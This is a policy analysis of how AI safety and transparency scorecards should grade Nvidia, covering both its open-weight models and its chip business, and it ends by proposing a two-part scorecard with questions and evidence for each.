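Of the 100 indicators in the transparency index, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. Most of the indicators that assume a developer runs its own model are in the last group, most clearly the five on usage data and the five on usage policies.

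Wan and colleagues scored five developers whose flagship models had open weights. The table shows their scores recalculated without those ten indicators, and then also without the seven on impact, such as which products, companies and governments use the model.

| Company | All 100 indicators | Without 10 | Without 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
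| DeepSeek | 32 | 32.2 | 34.9 |
| Meta | 31 | 32.2 | 33.7 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 25.6 | 27.7 |

No score moves by as much as three points, so the low scorers lost most of their points on questions that an open-weight developer can answer. For example, the seven indicators for post-deployment monitoring include bug bounties, rules for reporting flaws, and disclosure of security incidents. IBM earned all seven points although anyone can download its Granite models, while DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none.

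A similar calculation is impossible for the AI Safety Index because each reviewer weighs the indicators as they see fit. If a reviewer weighed them equally, the fine-tuning indicator, one of nine in one of six domains, would make up less than 2% of the overall grade.

Four more of those nine indicators are the results of safety benchmarks that other organisations built. Assessors could run such benchmarks on Ultra without Nvidia's permission. The results would need careful reading, because a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. In the Future of Life Institute's figures, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 refused 94% of the requests it should have refused on AIR-Bench, a test based on government rules and company policies. That was the best result of the eight models tested. On a set of hazardous virology questions, where a lower score is better, it scored 98.4 out of 100, which implies that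 it refused almost none of them. Both benchmarks test the model as released, so neither shows what it would do after retraining.

### What a chip supplier could answer

None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index concerns the sale of chips. The closest, on military use, covers companies that supply AI systems to armed forces, but it is unclear whether a processor would count as an AI system.

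The transparency index has nine indicators on computing power, but they are about the resources that a developer uses for its own model. Nvidia therefore appears in other companies' answers. Meta told Wan and colleagues that pre-training its flagship took 7.38 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. From that, anyone can work out a ceiling for the electricity the chips used:

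7.38 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 5.2 million kilowatt-hours

Meta also reported that training emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for American electricity. Outsiders can check this only because the supplier disclosed the chip's power rating and the customer its hours of use.

Nvidia could answer questions that no AI laboratory can:

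- How many advanced chips did it sell in each country and to each type of customer, and how many sales did its customer checks stop?
- How many suspected cases of smuggling did it learn about, and how long did it take to tell the authorities?
- Which flaws in its chips or their built-in software could have exposed a customer's model weights, and how quickly did it fix them?
- When chips are scarce, who gets them first, and does a customer's safety record affect the decision?
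- What safety conditions does it attach to its investments in laboratories and its guarantees for their data centers?
- How much electricity will the chips it sold this year use over their working lives?

Legislators and investors have already pressed Nvidia on smuggling, customer checks and energy. The questions about exposed weights, scarce chips and investment conditions are less familiar but may matter more to AI safety. For example, a flaw in a widely used chip could put several laboratories' models at risk at once, even if each laboratory secured its own systems well.

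### One standard for every developer

One position is that a company releasing capable models should meet the same standard as any laboratory. The Future of Life Institute takes this approach with the companies it selects. Its reviewers grade against absolute standards, which the Institute says ensures "consistent expectations regardless of company size or geography". They grade DeepSeek's open-weight models alongside OpenAI's closed ones.

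The best argument for judging Nvidia by the same standard as other model developers is that the danger a model poses to the public doesn't depend on how its maker makes money. A common standard also lets readers compare companies, and it gives a company no reason to describe itself in a way that reduces its duties.

Nvidia would presumably reply that it isn't developing a frontier model. Accepting that on its word would reward Nvidia for choosing a definition that hardly any company's models could meet. The AI Safety Index grades Z.ai but not Nvidia, which is also hard to justify by ability alone. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 beat Ultra on four of the eight tests in Nvidia's own comparison and lost on the other four.

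Nvidia is right that there must be a cut-off, since hundreds of organisations release models and most of them add no danger. The assessors should set it, using measurements that the company doesn't control. For example, they could include any company whose best model scores within ten points of the leading open-weight model on an outside index. Artificial Analysis put Ultra about six points behind Kimi K2.6, so Nvidia would have qualified. Ten points is arbitrary, but assessors could publish the threshold in advance and apply it to everyone.

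This rule would be better than choosing companies by their marketing or by whether they have signed voluntary commitments. Nvidia calls Ultra a frontier model in its advertising, but companies would soon choose other words if that were enough to put them in a scorecard. Some might also stop signing voluntary commitments.

### Testing a model that nobody can recall

A uniform standard may be too lenient for open-weight models, because it can give credit for safeguards that users can remove after downloading the weights. Meta's tests of Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship, illustrate the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta found that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and it released the model while keeping the weights private. It could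 not have relied on those safeguards if it had planned to publish the weights. An open-weight developer with the same test result should therefore base its decision on the risk without safeguards.

Testing before release also matters more when a company can't take the model back. Suppose a flaw causes one unit of harm a month and the developer discovers it after two months. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can then fix or withdraw the model, limiting the harm to two units. If people have downloaded the model and keep using it for two years, the harm totals 24 units. Catching the flaw before release would prevent twelve times as much harm in the second case.

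The calculation changes if people can already download an equally dangerous model, which is the best argument for going easy on Ultra.

However, the argument works only if somebody knows how dangerous the earlier models are. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests of GLM-5 before release, and the Institute found no details of any biological or chemical evaluations. Ultra may add nothing to the danger from the GLM models, but nobody knows how large that danger is. If every open-weight developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, nobody will measure the risk as the models improve.

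Nvidia already runs Ultra on its own servers, so it could easily make time for testing by offering a new model there first, letting outside testers retrain and probe a copy, and publishing the weights a few weeks later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Nvidia promotes Ultra on cost and speed, so a delay of that length should hurt it less than it would hurt a company that needs to release the most capable model first.

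Even good tests can miss abilities that users later draw out by finding better ways to prompt and retrain a model. An open-weight developer should therefore set its thresholds lower than a closed one would, to leave a margin for abilities its tests missed.

### Duties that follow a company's place in the supply chain

A second position is that duties should depend on what a company supplies. Wang and colleagues, for example, want governments to write separate commitments for each layer of the AI industry. In Nvidia's own framework, Simkin and colleagues similarly argue that much of the responsibility for an open model passes to whoever builds it into an application. Wan and colleagues apply the idea to a small extent in their scoring, awarding a point for naming the party that holds the missing information.

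The best argument for this position is that a duty is useless if the company can't carry it out. Nvidia can't watch how a hospital uses a downloaded copy of Nemotron, but the hospital can. Matching duties to each company's role also avoids empty credit, such as Nvidia's full marks for watermarking in the White House study.

Companies sometimes take this argument too far, as one did when it declined to take part in the transparency index because it sells mainly to other businesses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources behind their models. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have good reason to ask for this information.

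Dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. If a chatbot built on Nemotron gives someone dangerous advice, the chatbot's developer can blame Nvidia's training, Nvidia can blame the developer's missing filters, and the site that hosts the weights can say it only stores files. Under the transparency index's rule on missing information, each might earn a point for naming another. Assessors could close this gap by giving the point only if the party named can answer the question and has been asked to.

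A separate standard could also spare Nvidia from comparison. If it were the only company in its category, readers would have no way to tell whether its score was good. But AMD also designs AI chips and releases models, and so does Google, whose chips AI21 Labs used alongside Nvidia's to train its flagship model. Both indexes grade Google's models like everyone else's, with no allowance for its also being a chip designer, and Nvidia has no obvious claim to different treatment. Nvidia's role as a supplier is a reason to add questions about chips, but not to drop the questions about models.

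### Judging Nvidia by its chips

The third position is that assessors should judge Nvidia mainly on its control over computing power because that control matters so much. None of the organisations that compile the AI scorecards has adopted this. The legislators who want location checks on exported chips come closest, since they have questioned Nvidia about where its processors go and shown little interest in Nemotron.

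Part of the argument is that Nvidia's chips train models for many of the companies that the AI Safety Index covers, so a decision about whom to supply can affect far more people than the release of one mid-ranking model. Chips are also easier to control than weights, because they are physical objects that a company can count and refuse to sell, whereas anyone can copy a file for almost nothing. A supplier sees large orders long before the buyer has trained anything, so it could give governments early warning of a new developer.

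Nvidia knows little about how its chips are used after it sells them. Hyperscalers buy more than half of its data-center hardware and rent much of that computing power to customers they know better than Nvidia does. To judge whether a training run was dangerous, Nvidia would need details from laboratories whose models compete with its own Nemotron models, and it partly owns some of those laboratories. Few customers would want to share these details, and regulators already worried about Nvidia's market power might object.

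A scorecard that rewarded control for its own sake could do harm. It might give Nvidia points for a remote shut-off switch, which the company's security chief has argued would be a gift to hackers, or for refusing customers on vague suspicions. A better scorecard would reward steps Nvidia can take without policing the industry, such as following export rules, investigating warnings promptly, reporting what it finds and publishing the numbers.

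Judging Nvidia mainly by its chips would also excuse its models from scrutiny, though they are widely used. A cloud company or a government can limit some of the damage from a chip sold to the wrong customer, for instance by cutting off that customer's access, but nobody can do the same for weights Nvidia has published.

### A two-part scorecard

The most sensible arrangement is to grade Nvidia's models and its chip business separately. The model scorecard would use the same questions and standard for every open-weight developer, including Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, so that Nvidia couldn't claim to be a special case. The chip scorecard would cover companies that design AI chips, starting with Nvidia, AMD and Google.

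| Part | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models | What can the model do in cyberattacks and weapons work after testers remove its refusals? | Results from a retrained copy, the testers' names and the length of their access |
| Models | Which result would have stopped the release? | A threshold published before the tests began |
| Models | How much computing power did training take in total? | One figure, and an explanation of which stages it includes |
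| Models | How much of the test material was in the training data? | A measured overlap that outsiders can check against the published data |
| Models | What happens if someone finds a serious flaw after release? | A written procedure, a contact list and a record of past cases |
| Chips | How often do customer checks lead to a refusal or a cancelled contract? | Yearly counts by region, with a sample that an auditor has checked |
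| Chips | How does the company handle suspected smuggling? | A log of cases and dates, compared with court records |
| Chips | How quickly does it fix flaws that could expose customers' models? | Security bulletins and the dates of reports and repairs |
| Chips | What does it ask of the laboratories it finances? | A summary of the safety terms in its contracts |

Assessors should score Nvidia's chips and its models separately. If they averaged the two scores, a company with 80 for its models and 20 for its chips would get the same 50 as a company with 50 for each, and Nvidia could make up for silence about chip smuggling by publishing more training data. Assessors should also decide which questions don't apply to a company before they read its answers, and leave those questions out of the total instead of counting them as passed.

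Most of the evidence for the first part is available. Outsiders can download Ultra, retrain it and test it, although they can't recover the thresholds Nvidia had in mind before release. Scoring Nvidia without its help would still understate its openness. On 59% of the resource indicators in the 2025 transparency index, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. Wan and colleagues also found that their automated agent was weakest on the resource indicators, since the answers tend to be buried in a few long documents. Nvidia publishes such documents, so people would have to do most of the reading.

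The second part depends on records that only the companies hold. Nvidia has good reasons not to name its customers or explain exactly how it screens them, but an auditor could see the full records and publish totals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, the developer cannot tie payment to the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The law covers safety frameworks for AI models, but the same rules would work for export controls and customer checks. The ban on financial interests would be especially important for Nvidia because it owns shares in so many AI companies.

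Nvidia might refuse to take part, as it did with the transparency index. Court records would then provide some of the evidence on smuggling, and assessors could print "declined to answer" beside each question. They should also publish any reason Nvidia gives and attribute it to the company, which Wan and colleagues did not do.
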